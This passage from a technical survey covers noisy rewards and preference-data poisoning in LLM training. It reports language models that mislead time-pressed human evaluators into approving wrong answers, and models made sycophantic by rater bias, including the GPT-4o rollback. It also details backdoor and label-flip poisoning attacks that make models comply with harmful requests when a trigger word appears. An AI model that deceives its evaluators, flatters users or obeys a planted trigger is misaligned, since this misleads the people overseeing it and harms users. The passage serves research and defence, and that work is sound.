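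A solution that passes only after many failed attempts is suspect even when the answer key is right. Suppose a checker accepts 5% of flawed solutions. About 5% of the accepted solutions are flawed if the model solves a problem half the time, but 49% are flawed if it solves the problem 5% of the time. When Rao and colleagues had experts reread accepted solutions, the experts rejected 28% of those from problems where two attempts had been enough to get both a pass and a failure, and 49% where it had taken five to eight. Two AI judges found the same trend but rejected at most half as many, so an audit by an AI judge can badly understate the problem.

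### What false positives and false negatives do to GRPO

For errors that depend only on whether a response is correct, the damage is easier to calculate. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, follow the probability $p$ that the model gives a wrong answer. With η for the learning rate and $\tilde\sigma$ for the standard deviation of the noisy rewards, it changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\tilde\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

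The theory predicts that wrong answers disappear when $J$ is positive and come to dominate when it is negative. When $J$ is zero, the model drifts. Experiments with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that wrote Python code matched these predictions, with accuracy rising or falling according to the sign of $J$. The theory also implies that noise with a positive $J$ only slows training, so a model trained for long enough reaches the same accuracy as with clean rewards.

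The division by $\tilde\sigma$ means that two checkers with the same $J$ can differ. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, show that noise multiplies GRPO's gradient by $J\sigma/\tilde\sigma$, where σ is the standard deviation of the correct rewards. Here is that factor for three checkers with $J$ = 0.8:

| Errors | Model solves the problem 5% of the time | 50% | 95% |
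|---|---|---|---|
| ρ⁺ = 20%, ρ⁻ = 0 | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| ρ⁺ = 10%, ρ⁻ = 10% | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| ρ⁺ = 0, ρ⁻ = 20% | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.41 |

False positives do the most harm on problems the model rarely solves, because they obscure the few real successes, while false negatives do the most harm near the end of learning. This may explain why, in experiments by Rad and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi cite, accuracy at $J$ = 0.3 reached 14.6% when most errors were false positives and 16.0% when most were false negatives. Even with clean rewards, the model solved only 20.8% of the problems, so most were hard for it.

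El Mansouri and colleagues disagree that noise only slows training. They prove that with a KL penalty, noisy rewards also lower the final accuracy, because a weaker reward signal has to balance the same pull towards the reference model. The size of the drop depends on β, the strength of the penalty. For a model that starts at 30% accuracy with a very high β of 2, their formula gives a final accuracy of 54% with clean rewards and 39% when both error rates are 30%. With a more typical β of 0.04, both final accuracies are almost 100%. The large losses in practice therefore probably come more from short training than from the penalty.

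### What correcting the reward gains

If the error rates are known, a simple formula removes the bias from each observed reward $\tilde r$:

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \rho^+}{1-\rho^+-\rho^-}$$

The corrected reward, averaged over the random errors, equals the true reward. rDPO uses the same idea to correct a preference loss for a known flip rate. But the correction only shifts and rescales the rewards, and GRPO's normalization cancels both changes. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also estimate what the standard deviation would be with correct rewards and divide by that. Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out the division, doesn't need this extra step.

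They tested the correction with Dr. GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after adding random errors to the rewards:

| Model | ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ | Clean rewards | Noisy, uncorrected | Noisy, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 10%, 20% | 74.3% | 69.4% | 71.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 30%, 40% | 74.3% | 62.2% | 68.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10%, 20% | 65.7% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 30%, 40% | 65.7% | 50.2% | 54.7% |

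At the lower error rates, the corrected Llama model beats the one trained on clean rewards by 5 points. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as a regularizer. A simpler possibility is that some of the improvement comes from better tuning rather than the removal of noise. With one pair of error rates for all prompts, subtracting the group average removes the correction's shift and leaves only its scaling, which multiplies every score by $1/J$. This is the same as weakening the KL penalty and taking larger steps, which might have helped the clean run too.

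With real reward models, the gains on GSM8K were 2.3 to 6.7 points. The researchers estimated each reward model's error rates by giving it correct solutions and solutions with some numbers altered. They found ρ⁺ = 2% and ρ⁻ = 39% for one reward model, and 22% and 32% for another. The first has the higher $J$ (0.59 against 0.46), yet without correction both policies did worse with it. Altered numbers may poorly represent the mistakes a policy makes on its own.

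The correction also assumes that all wrong responses are equally likely to be marked correct, which is false when the answer key contains the model's own mistakes. Zhu and Kang tested a related correction on such a key, with half the answers wrong, and gave it the true error rates. It did no better overall than plain GRPO, and neither did four other modified algorithms. All of them scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with a correct key.

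### Asking again

Online training is often said to repair noisy labels because it keeps collecting new ones. New labels help only if their errors are independent. When three annotators each err 20% of the time and the majority decides, the result is wrong if exactly two err or all three do:

$$3\varepsilon^2(1-\varepsilon)+\varepsilon^3 = 3(0.04)(0.8)+0.008 = 0.104$$

Three votes cut the error rate from 20% to 10.4%, and five cut it to 5.8%. But voting raises the error rate on any kind of pair where a shared bias makes each annotator wrong more than half the time. If each is wrong 60% of the time, the majority of three is wrong 65% of the time.

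Even when label errors are random, labelling more pairs once can be more informative than voting on fewer pairs. By the rule that the information in a label scales with (1 − 2ε)², 3,000 pairs with one label each at an error rate of ε = 20% are equivalent to 1,080 clean pairs. Using the same 3,000 judgements to take a majority of three votes on each of 1,000 pairs gives the equivalent of 627. Collecting new pairs is therefore better if responses are cheap to generate and the loss corrects for the flips. Repeated votes make more sense when training treats each label as certain.

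AI judges are a cheap source of extra votes, but they tend to be wrong on the same items. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine judges, which makes the panel equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Repeated votes from a checker with a wrong answer key overlap even more, because it returns the same verdict every time.

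The policy's own answers can also be used to correct the key, as in Yang and colleagues' online label refinement. For each problem, the method records the model's most common answer in every pass through the data. After five passes, it replaces the key's answer with the model's most common one if that answer's share has been rising and it has been the most common answer in more passes than any other. When half the key was wrong, this raised the average mathematics score from 36.1 to 44.9 for unreachable wrong answers and from 35.5 to 41.9 for reachable ones. More than 90% of the answers it selected were correct. Ignoring the key and rewarding agreement with the model's majority answer gave 36.9, so even a half-wrong key was useful when combined with the model's votes.

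Refinement works because practice on problems with correct answers also improves the model on the others. Yang and colleagues prove that the model can come to favor the right answer under several conditions, one of which is that it initially gives that answer more often than the wrong one in the key. This condition can fail on hard problems. Gupta and Joshi cite one study in which the majority answer was wrong on 26% of MATH-500 problems and 73% of the harder 2024 AIME problems. When 90% of the key was wrong, refinement gained only 1.2 points for unreachable answers and 3.4 for reachable ones.

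Rewards based on a majority vote among the model's own responses can also become less accurate during training. At the start of one run that Gupta and Joshi describe, only 37% of the majority answers were correct, but 92% of the rewards were correct, because most wrong responses also differed from the wrong majority answer and so were rightly marked wrong. In a different run, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps as the model's responses became more uniform, while the rewards kept rising.

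A few trusted labels can prevent this if the problems to label are chosen well. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) combines the model's own labels with true answers for a small set of problems, selected by estimating where a correction would help most. Gupta and Joshi report that obtaining answers for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the method selected the problems, but not when they were selected at random. A second check can also catch correct responses that were wrongly rejected. TinyV, a small checking model, rechecks only the responses that a rule-based checker has rejected, many of which are correct. It added 2.6 to 2.8 points and increased training time by 6%.

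Choosing preference pairs to query again is harder because there is no answer key to check the labels against. Standard reward models are about as confident on disputed pairs as on undisputed ones, so selecting pairs with uncertain scores would miss many that are worth querying again. Pairs on which separately trained reward models disagree may be better candidates, but this method would not reveal a bias that the models share.

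## Experiments with deliberately poisoned preference data

An adversary can choose which labels to change, and so may be able to teach a model one specific behaviour with a share of wrong labels that would hardly matter if they were random errors by careless annotators.

### Why a few chosen labels can do more than many random ones

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, explain the difference for DPO policies whose log-probabilities are linear in known features, apart from normalization. Let $v$ be the difference in features between the two responses and $h$ the implicit reward gap in favour of the correct winner. A correct label contributes $-\sigma(-h)\beta v$ to the gradient of the loss, and the reversed label contributes $\sigma(h)\beta v$. A flip therefore changes the gradient by

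$$\sigma(h)\beta v + \sigma(-h)\beta v = \beta v$$

The gap $h$ drops out, so the effect of a flip doesn't depend on what the model has learned so far. Someone who has the dataset can calculate every flip's effect before training begins, and the effects of several flips add up.

Suppose an attacker flips 100 preference labels and each flip shifts the gradient by a distance of 1. The total shift is only 10 if the individual shifts are at right angles to one another, and 100 if they all point the same way. It can still reach 33 when no two shifts have a cosine above 0.1, so even a little similarity helps the attacker. Random flips hit a cross-section of the dataset, so they mostly weaken the preferences the model would otherwise learn, whereas an attacker who chooses which labels to flip can train the model to learn different ones.

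A backdoor makes poisoning even easier. The trigger appears in every poisoned prompt and in no clean prompt, so the clean labels never contradict the poisoned ones. If 0.5% of pairs are poisoned this way, ε is 0.5% for the whole dataset but 100% for prompts with the trigger. By contrast, an attacker who wants worse behaviour on all prompts has to outweigh the correct labels on similar prompts.

### A backdoor has to survive two stages of PPO training

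*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) simulated a malicious annotator in a pipeline with a reward model and PPO. The experiments used Llama 2 7B and 13B and about 42,500 pairs from Anthropic's HH data, in which annotators had chosen the less harmful response. The backdoor was meant to make the model comply with any harmful request that contained a secret word.

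Poisoning 0.5% of the pairs (about 212) reduced how often the reward model preferred the safe response to a triggered prompt from 75% to 44%. Poisoning 4% reduced it to about 30%. On ordinary prompts, the model's accuracy stayed about the same even with 10% of the pairs poisoned, so a standard test would not have detected the attack.

The policy was much harder to corrupt. The backdoor survived PPO only when about 5% of the pairs were poisoned. During PPO the attacker can neither write responses nor label them, so the policy has to produce a harmful response to a triggered prompt by itself before the reward model can reinforce it. With 0.5% of pairs poisoned, only one training prompt in 200 contains the trigger. Even that rate assumes developers reuse the reward model's prompts for PPO. If they used a separate, clean set, the trigger would never appear during PPO.

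Rando and Tramèr found that poisoning less than 5% of the preference data was enough when the models trained for more passes over the data or when the attack covered a single topic, such as murder.

### Does DPO need eight times less poison than PPO?

*Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the often-cited claim that poisoning 0.5% of the data is enough to backdoor DPO, while backdooring PPO takes at least 4%. Pathmanathan and colleagues used DPO to train 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma models on the same HH pairs that Rando and Tramèr had used.

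The low figure applies only to selected pairs. The researchers trained a DPO model on clean labels, then poisoned the pairs it ranked most confidently. The table compares this method with poisoning random pairs, after five passes over the data. The scores come from a clean reward model and measure how much more harmful the responses are when the trigger is present. A score of zero means the trigger has no effect.

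| Share poisoned | Llama 2, random | Llama 2, selected | Mistral, random | Mistral, selected | Gemma, random | Gemma, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.08 | 2.46 | 0.14 | 1.62 | −0.12 | 2.49 |
| 1% | 0.36 | 2.95 | 0.58 | 4.57 | 1.80 | 5.00 |
| 4% | 3.02 | 5.55 | 3.01 | 6.22 | 5.25 | 5.98 |
| 5% | 4.26 | 5.80 | 3.57 | 6.85 | 6.27 | 7.23 |

Poisoning a random 0.5% of the data had almost no effect on any of the models. With random selection, attacks on DPO had to poison about 4 to 5% of the data, the same as for PPO. Pathmanathan and colleagues say this in their paper, but citations of it tend to omit the point.

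Even for selected pairs, 0.5% is a low estimate of how much poison is needed. On Llama 2, it came close to the effect of 4% random poison, and after five training passes GPT-4 rated the two models' responses as almost equally harmful, at 3.42 and 3.43 on a five-point scale. After two passes, the ratings were only 2.09 with selected pairs and 1.99 with random ones. On Mistral and Gemma, 0.5% selected poison had only about half the effect of 4% random poison, so 1% is a fairer estimate for those models.

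The evidence on the PPO side of the comparison is weaker. It comes from Rando and Tramèr, who also tried poisoning the pairs with the largest reward gap between the harmless and the harmful response. This worked no better than poisoning random pairs, but they tested it on the reward model, which 212 random pairs had already compromised. The PPO stage was the main obstacle to the attack, and this test doesn't show whether selected pairs would get through it more easily.

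Choosing which preference labels to flip can be an effective attack on a reward-model pipeline, at least when the attacker's goal is relatively mild. *RLHFPoison* introduces RankPoison, an attack that selects which labels to flip so that the trained model writes longer responses. The attack made responses longer without harming the model's safety training.

Pathmanathan and colleagues ran one comparison of their own between PPO and DPO, with a random 10% of pairs poisoned, and the two did about equally badly. That rate is well above what the backdoor needs to work on either method, so the result gives little indication of which one can be compromised with less poisoned data. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors in Large Language Model Alignment* (Baumann, 2024) applied the same kind of backdoor to four offline losses (DPO, IPO, KTO and ORPO) and compared the results with the earlier ones.

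A fair comparison of DPO and PPO would start from one base model and one set of poisoned pairs. One copy would be trained with DPO and the other with a reward model and PPO, with equal passes over the labels and the same judge at the end. Both would need random and selected poison at several rates, because the effect rises gradually. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that *PoisonBench*, a benchmark of such attacks, found a log-linear effect. The attacker would also have to choose pairs separately for each pipeline, since the pairs that most influence a DPO policy may not be those that most influence a PPO policy. The experimenter should also run PPO both with and without triggered prompts. I suspect PPO would still look somewhat safer without them, because it would not train the policy on the trigger.

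Selecting the most influential pairs also requires the attacker to have the dataset and a model like the victim's. The most influential pairs for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for Mistral or Gemma. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5%, so an attacker without access to the victim model could sometimes use a substitute, with some loss of effectiveness.

### More training doesn't wash the poison out

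A second pass over the data recovered much of the performance lost to random flips. In Pathmanathan and colleagues' experiments, however, more passes generally made backdoors stronger, as did a lower β. *DPOison-VL* (2026) reports that, in a small model that handles images and text, an attack that poisoned 8% of the preference data was strong by the second pass on two of three tasks and was still present after five.

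Filtering also failed to catch most of the poison when Pathmanathan and colleagues poisoned 5% of the data and tried to find the poisoned pairs by their internal representations, by clustering their gradients and by removing the 10% of pairs with the highest loss. The failure of the high-loss filter matters for the robust losses because several of them, including ROPO's filter, treat a high loss as a sign of a wrong label. Once a model has learned what the trigger means, its predictions match the poisoned labels, so their loss is low. Removing the pairs with the *lowest* loss did catch about 60% of the selected poison, but it missed most of the random poison, and an attacker who knew about the filter could presumably avoid it.

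### Without a trigger, the attacker needs far more

Pathmanathan and colleagues also flipped labels without adding a trigger, to make Mistral more harmful in general. Flipping about 25% of the labels, carefully selected, cancelled the safety signal in the data as effectively as flipping 50% at random. That 25% is about 10,600 pairs, fifty times the 212 used for the backdoor. An attacker seems unlikely to control a quarter of all labels except in a very careless project.

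Checking the prompts matters as much as checking the labels, because an annotator who can only judge other people's prompts can't plant a trigger in them.

### Bounds on the poison needed to steer a whole policy

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, ask how many pairs an attacker must add to a clean dataset to make the trained policy match a target policy. Their attacker knows everything about the learner and can invent pairs with any difference in features. For DPO with $n$ clean pairs, the number of poisoned pairs is at least

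$$\frac{\lambda}{0.28}\,(D - t)^2 - n$$

when $D - t$ is positive. $D$ is the distance between the parameters of the target and of the reference model, $t$ is the error the attacker tolerates, and λ is the strength of a penalty on moving away from the reference model's parameters.

Comparing this with an upper limit for RLHF, they conclude that DPO becomes harder to steer, relative to RLHF, the further the target lies from the reference model. This is compatible with the claim that DPO is easier to poison, because the two results concern different obstacles. In the theory, the RLHF learner finds the exact best policy for its reward model, so corrupting the reward model also corrupts the policy. In Rando and Tramèr's experiments, most of the poison failed at the step from reward model to policy.

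The bound is also weak at realistic dataset sizes. With 10,000 clean pairs and λ = 1, it is negative until $D - t$ exceeds about 53. Ordinary DPO has no such penalty, so λ is zero and the formula gives no guarantee. I wouldn't use the bound to choose between the two methods.

Yang, Xu and Lai study the attacker who can only flip existing labels. Such an attacker is limited to the directions that the dataset already contains, and finding out whether any set of flips reaches a given target is NP-hard in general. They prove that the number of flips must be at least

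$$\frac{\|g\| - t}{2\beta}$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the clean loss at the target policy and $t$ now measures the gradient the attacker can leave uncancelled. The loss sums over pairs, so if a developer doubles the dataset with similar pairs, $g$ roughly doubles and so does the minimum number of flips. For an attack on the whole policy, then, the share of poisoned labels matters more than the count.

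Their experiments show that an attacker can find effective flips quickly when a solution is guaranteed to exist. In one test, they flipped 7 of 50 pairs from SHP, a dataset of online forum preferences, and computed the resulting policy. They then gave this policy to two search methods as the target, and both recovered exactly those seven flips in under a second. The policy trained on the flipped labels was 19 times as far from the clean policy as from the target. Because the researchers built every target from a known set of flips, the experiments don't show whether a few flips in a real dataset could produce a policy that an attacker would want to plant.

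### Trimming the pairs that could do the most harm

The size of a flip's effect, $s = \beta\|v\|$, is the same whichever way the label points, so a developer can compute it without knowing which labels an attacker has changed. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) uses this in a defence called Trim-K, which removes the $K$ pairs with the largest potential effect. Soft-Trim-K keeps those pairs but gives them less weight. Both methods need an upper limit on the number of flips, which they use as $K$.

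The guarantee assumes a policy that is linear in its features and training that stays near the reference model. With $N$ pairs sorted by effect, largest first, the gradient differs from that of plain DPO on clean data by at most

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K}s_j \;+\; \frac{K\,s_{K+1}}{N} \;+\; \frac{K\,s_{K+1}}{N-K}$$

The first two terms bound the harm from discarding data, and the third bounds the effect of flips among the remaining pairs. But the first term alone already bounds the damage to plain DPO, so this formula can't be used to show that trimming helps. A sharper version replaces the first two terms with the difference between the trimmed and full gradients on clean labels. That difference is small if the discarded pairs give much the same gradient as the rest, though a developer without clean labels can't measure it. Mandal, Nika and colleagues (2025), in *Corruption Robust Offline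 Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, also seek provable guarantees for offline training, and allow an adversary to alter the responses as well as the labels.

The main Trim-K experiment trained a linear model on fixed text features, using 160,000 SHP pairs with 30% of the labels flipped. Scores are KL divergences from a policy trained on clean labels, so lower is better. When the attack hit the pairs with the largest potential effect, plain DPO scored 0.155, Soft-Trim-K 0.064 and Trim-K 0.018. Trim-K was bound to do well in this test, because the attack flipped exactly the 48,000 pairs that it removes. Its remaining divergence of 0.018 comes essentially from training without those pairs, and would also occur on clean data.

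Trimming helped only a little when the flipped labels were chosen to reach a target policy. DPO with an added penalty for moving away from the reference model scored 0.130, and adding trimming lowered the score to 0.118.

$K$ is hard to choose because the guarantee no longer holds if it is too low, and the developer throws away good data if it is too high. Across three datasets, trimming with the penalty beat plain DPO when the attacker flipped 20 to 30% of labels, but with smaller attacks the defence could do more damage than it prevented. Backdoors work at poisoning rates of 0.5 to 5%, where trimming helps least, and the main experiment didn't include one.

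### False facts from ordinary users' ratings

All these attackers can edit a dataset or join the annotation team. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker with an ordinary account on a chatbot that learns from its users' ratings. The attacker can write prompts and rate responses up or down, but the model has to produce the false statement itself. Users' ratings can also bias a model unintentionally, but this attacker wants it to learn a particular falsehood.

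The researchers simulated this with Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, which they trained mainly with KTO on 2,000 examples, 10% of them from the attacker. Before the attack, the model chose a false statement about an invented animal in 5% of multiple-choice questions. Afterwards it did so in 51% or 65%, depending on how the attacker worded the prompts. When the attacker could write training examples directly, the figure rose to 97%. The model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed.

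The attack mostly failed with DPO. The false answer appeared in 11% of multiple-choice questions and 5% of open-ended responses. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to KTO, which seems inconsistent with KTO's 51% and 65%. It is unclear from their wording whether 11% is the rate or the increase, but it is far lower than KTO's figure either way. The comparison covers only one dataset and one poison rate, so it doesn't establish that DPO is safer in general.

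The KTO attack was also less effective on open-ended questions. With 1,000 to 5,000 training examples, 10 to 40% of them poisoned, the model reverted to its original knowledge when asked about the invented animal or the false financial news without answer options. With 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, it gave the false content in 16% of responses. The attack was more effective with insecure code. After training with only 200 poisoned examples, 60% of the model's open-ended solutions contained the unsafe pattern. The model already knew that pattern from ordinary code, so the attacker only had to make it more likely.

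For false financial news in multiple-choice form, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. The model chose the false headline 34% of the time before the attack, and 73% of the time after training on 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones. The apparent conflict with the theory for whole policies arises because clean data plays a different role in each case. Ordinary ratings counteract an attempt to change the model's behaviour everywhere, but they don't cover one invented headline, so adding more of them doesn't weaken that attack.

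### Attackers who react to the learner

A user who attacks a deployed chatbot can check whether the attack worked on the next version and try again. Experiments with a fixed set of poisoned examples do not test this kind of repeated attack. In *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) wrote that nobody had systematically studied attacks on online preference learning. Their own analysis covers small decision problems rather than language models.

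The attacker sits between the people who compare the learner's behaviour and the learner. It leaves comparisons unchanged when the learner follows the attacker's target policy, and otherwise alters them to make all other behaviour look worthless. The target policy then provably looks best to the learner, and the learner provably ends up close to it. The second result needs its own proof because two policies can earn nearly the same reward while behaving differently.

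The attack requires few alterations because, as the online learner's estimates shift towards the target policy, it tries other behaviour less often. If only 1% of later comparisons involve other behaviour, the attacker has to alter at most 1% of them. Someone poisoning a fixed dataset doesn't benefit from this shift and has to place every wrong label in advance.

As a defence, Yang, Lyu and colleagues raise the learner's reward estimates by an amount that depends on how many comparisons the attacker could have altered. This keeps the learner trying options that the feedback has made look bad. They prove that this works against any attacker who alters no more comparisons than assumed. The drawback is that the learner spends more time on behaviour that really is bad, which matters if real users are exposed to it.

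This attacker is very powerful, since it can intercept any comparison and knows which behaviour is in the target policy. Someone with a few accounts on a rating site could do much less. The corruption bounds for online learning already cover an adversary who reacts to past rounds, but there too the damage grows with the amount of corruption.

The defender can also adapt. *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning* (Nika, Singla and Radanovic, 2023) models attack and defence as a repeated game in which the defender keeps adjusting a setting of its defence. Over $T$ rounds, the total loss of the defender's algorithm exceeds that of the best fixed setting by an amount of order $\sqrt{T}$, so the average gap per round shrinks towards zero. Even the best setting of this particular defence may protect poorly, however. The paper studies poisoned rewards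 in general reinforcement learning, not preference pairs.

### One dataset to audit, or a stream

An attacker has only one chance to poison a fixed dataset, before training starts. The developer can take weeks to audit it, remove everything from a suspicious annotator and train again. But if the dataset is public, the attacker can study it just as long and pick the most influential pairs to poison. The model also trains on the poisoned pairs again with every pass over the data.

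PPO with a frozen reward model is vulnerable in the same way, but the attacker must also get the policy to learn the behaviour during PPO, which the developer can make harder by using prompts from a different source. The risk for iterative DPO with a frozen preference model is less clear, because its hard labels could amplify a backdoor if the training prompts include triggered ones.

A stream of live ratings gives an attacker a new chance to poison the data at every update. The attacker can watch the results and needs to find only one lapse in checking. Unlike with a fixed dataset, developers can limit how much any account contributes, hold back new ratings until someone has checked them, and return to an earlier model if an update goes wrong. A limit per account would help most against attacks like the one on financial news, where 100 coordinated examples had a large effect that thousands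 of honest ones didn't dilute. Returning to an earlier model helps only if someone notices the change, and Rando and Tramèr's reward models passed ordinary tests even with a tenth of their data poisoned.

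## Biased feedback from users and evaluators

Limiting how much each account can contribute helps against a few coordinated attackers, but not against a preference that most honest users share. If most people give higher ratings to responses that praise them, collecting more ratings only makes the estimate of that preference more precise.

### How a fixed bonus grows during training

Suppose raters add one point to the reward of any response that flatters the user. Suppose also that flattering responses are half a point worse than plain ones, because they leave out a correction the user needs. Raters will then see the flattering responses as half a point better and prefer them in 62% of comparisons. Chance might hide this preference in 100 comparisons, but not in 10,000.

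Suppose the starting model flatters in 5% of its responses. In each round of online training, the policy generates new responses, raters compare them, and the policy moves to the optimum for β = 0.5, with the previous round's policy as the reference model. Each round multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(0.5/0.5), or about 2.7.

| Rounds of training | Responses that flatter | Random pairs in which only one response flatters |
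|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 12.5% | 21.9% |
| 2 | 28.0% | 40.3% |
| 3 | 51.4% | 50.0% |
| 5 | 88.7% | 20.1% |

The bonus shows up only in pairs where one response flatters and the other doesn't. These pairs are rare at first but make up half of all comparisons by the third round. Flattery also changes the outcome of more comparisons as the policy improves, because a good model's responses differ little in quality, and a one-point bonus can reverse a small difference but not a three-point one.

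A fixed dataset from the starting model contains only the comparisons in the first row. Among 10,000 pairs, about 950 have exactly one flattering response, and labelers prefer that response in about 590 of them, which is enough for DPO to learn the bonus. With β = 0.1, DPO's optimal policy on those pairs flatters in 88.7% of its responses, the same rate as after five online rounds.

A fixed set of preference pairs protects the model from a rater bias only if the bias affects few of the pairs. If the starting model flattered once in 1,000 responses, about 20 of the 10,000 pairs would include a flattering response. Raters biased toward flattery might choose that response in 12 of the 20 pairs, but random choices would favor it at least that often about a quarter of the time. Live raters would see just as few of these pairs at first, but they would see more after any update that increased flattery.

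Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the general rule for sycophancy, which they define as agreement with a user's false belief. If the starting model agrees with probability $p$, the odds after optimization are

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of exp(reward/β) over the starting model's agreeing responses and $m_0$ is the same average over its correcting responses. A model that almost never agrees with false beliefs therefore changes little under mild optimization.

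The exponential gives great weight to rare, high-scoring responses. Suppose every correction has a reward of 0, while 99% of agreeing responses have a reward of −1 and 1% have a reward of 3. Agreement has a lower average reward than correction, and training with β = 2 makes it less likely. With β = 0.5, however, the few high-scoring responses dominate and the odds of agreement quadruple. Checking only the reward model's average scores would not reveal this risk.

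### Do reward models contain such a bonus?

Raters seem to favour agreement with the user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, by Sharma and colleagues, analysed existing human preference data and, as summarized in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views. Reward models and AI judges also overrate some features of style. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) lists length, bullet points, jargon and vagueness among them.

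To measure how much reward models favor agreement, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing responses had the higher average reward. In best-of-$n$ sampling, drawing more samples increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others.

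They also conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answer, because a user who holds a false belief will find agreement convincing. Chatbot users rate answers to their own prompts. Nobody has yet tested the conjecture in a controlled comparison.

### The GPT-4o rollback

The best-known case in a deployed system is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on Sunday, April 27, and on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

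In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It later gave more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the other rewards used in reinforcement learning. Other changes included fresher data and better use of the model's memory of past conversations, and each had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believed that together the changes had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

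This account fits the theory, but it doesn't establish how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI called it an early assessment and didn't publish the new reward's weight, a comparison with a model trained without that reward, or measurements of sycophancy before and after the update. The episode also can't show whether offline training on the same ratings would have done better.

Before release, the new model did well on standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test among its release checks and gave more weight to the trial than to the testers' concerns. The trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal the new reward used. If users overrate flattery, their ratings will favour the flattering model both in training and in the trial.

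### A live test with one reward changed

Meta tested the effect of user feedback in a controlled experiment, which the GPT-4o case lacks. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which chatbot messages users would react to with a heart. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight of this reward. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

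| Weight of the heart reward | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The models became more cheerful and sometimes ended conversations for no reason. At the highest weight, one model said goodbye in several consecutive messages to a user who was typing gibberish. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get a heart, since people tend to react at the end of a pleasant exchange. The reward model learned this correlation, and training against it made the policy say goodbye more often, though users hadn't asked for that.

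The 28% gain is small in absolute terms because only about 0.1% of messages got a heart at baseline. It amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. In the same number of messages, the model used "bye" about 2,080 more times. Han and colleagues prefer the lower weight, which produced no repetitive goodbyes, but the model trained with it still used "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline.

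### Evaluators who run out of time

Paid evaluators have less reason than users to enjoy flattery, but they can still miss mistakes. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether PPO makes mistakes harder for evaluators to find. One model with 7 billion parameters answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote short programs.

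For the questions, the reward came from two reward models, one trained on human judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, the reward was 1 if the code passed the problem's two simplest tests and 0 otherwise, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check code with a few simple tests.

Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements and didn't know which outputs came from the model trained with PPO.

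| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after PPO | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

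Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. In the first case, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time. If the share of correct answers stayed constant, about 11 of the 15.6 points added to their error rate came from accepting wrong answers and about 5 from rejecting right ones. When most evaluators are misled by the same argument, a majority vote would not correct the error.

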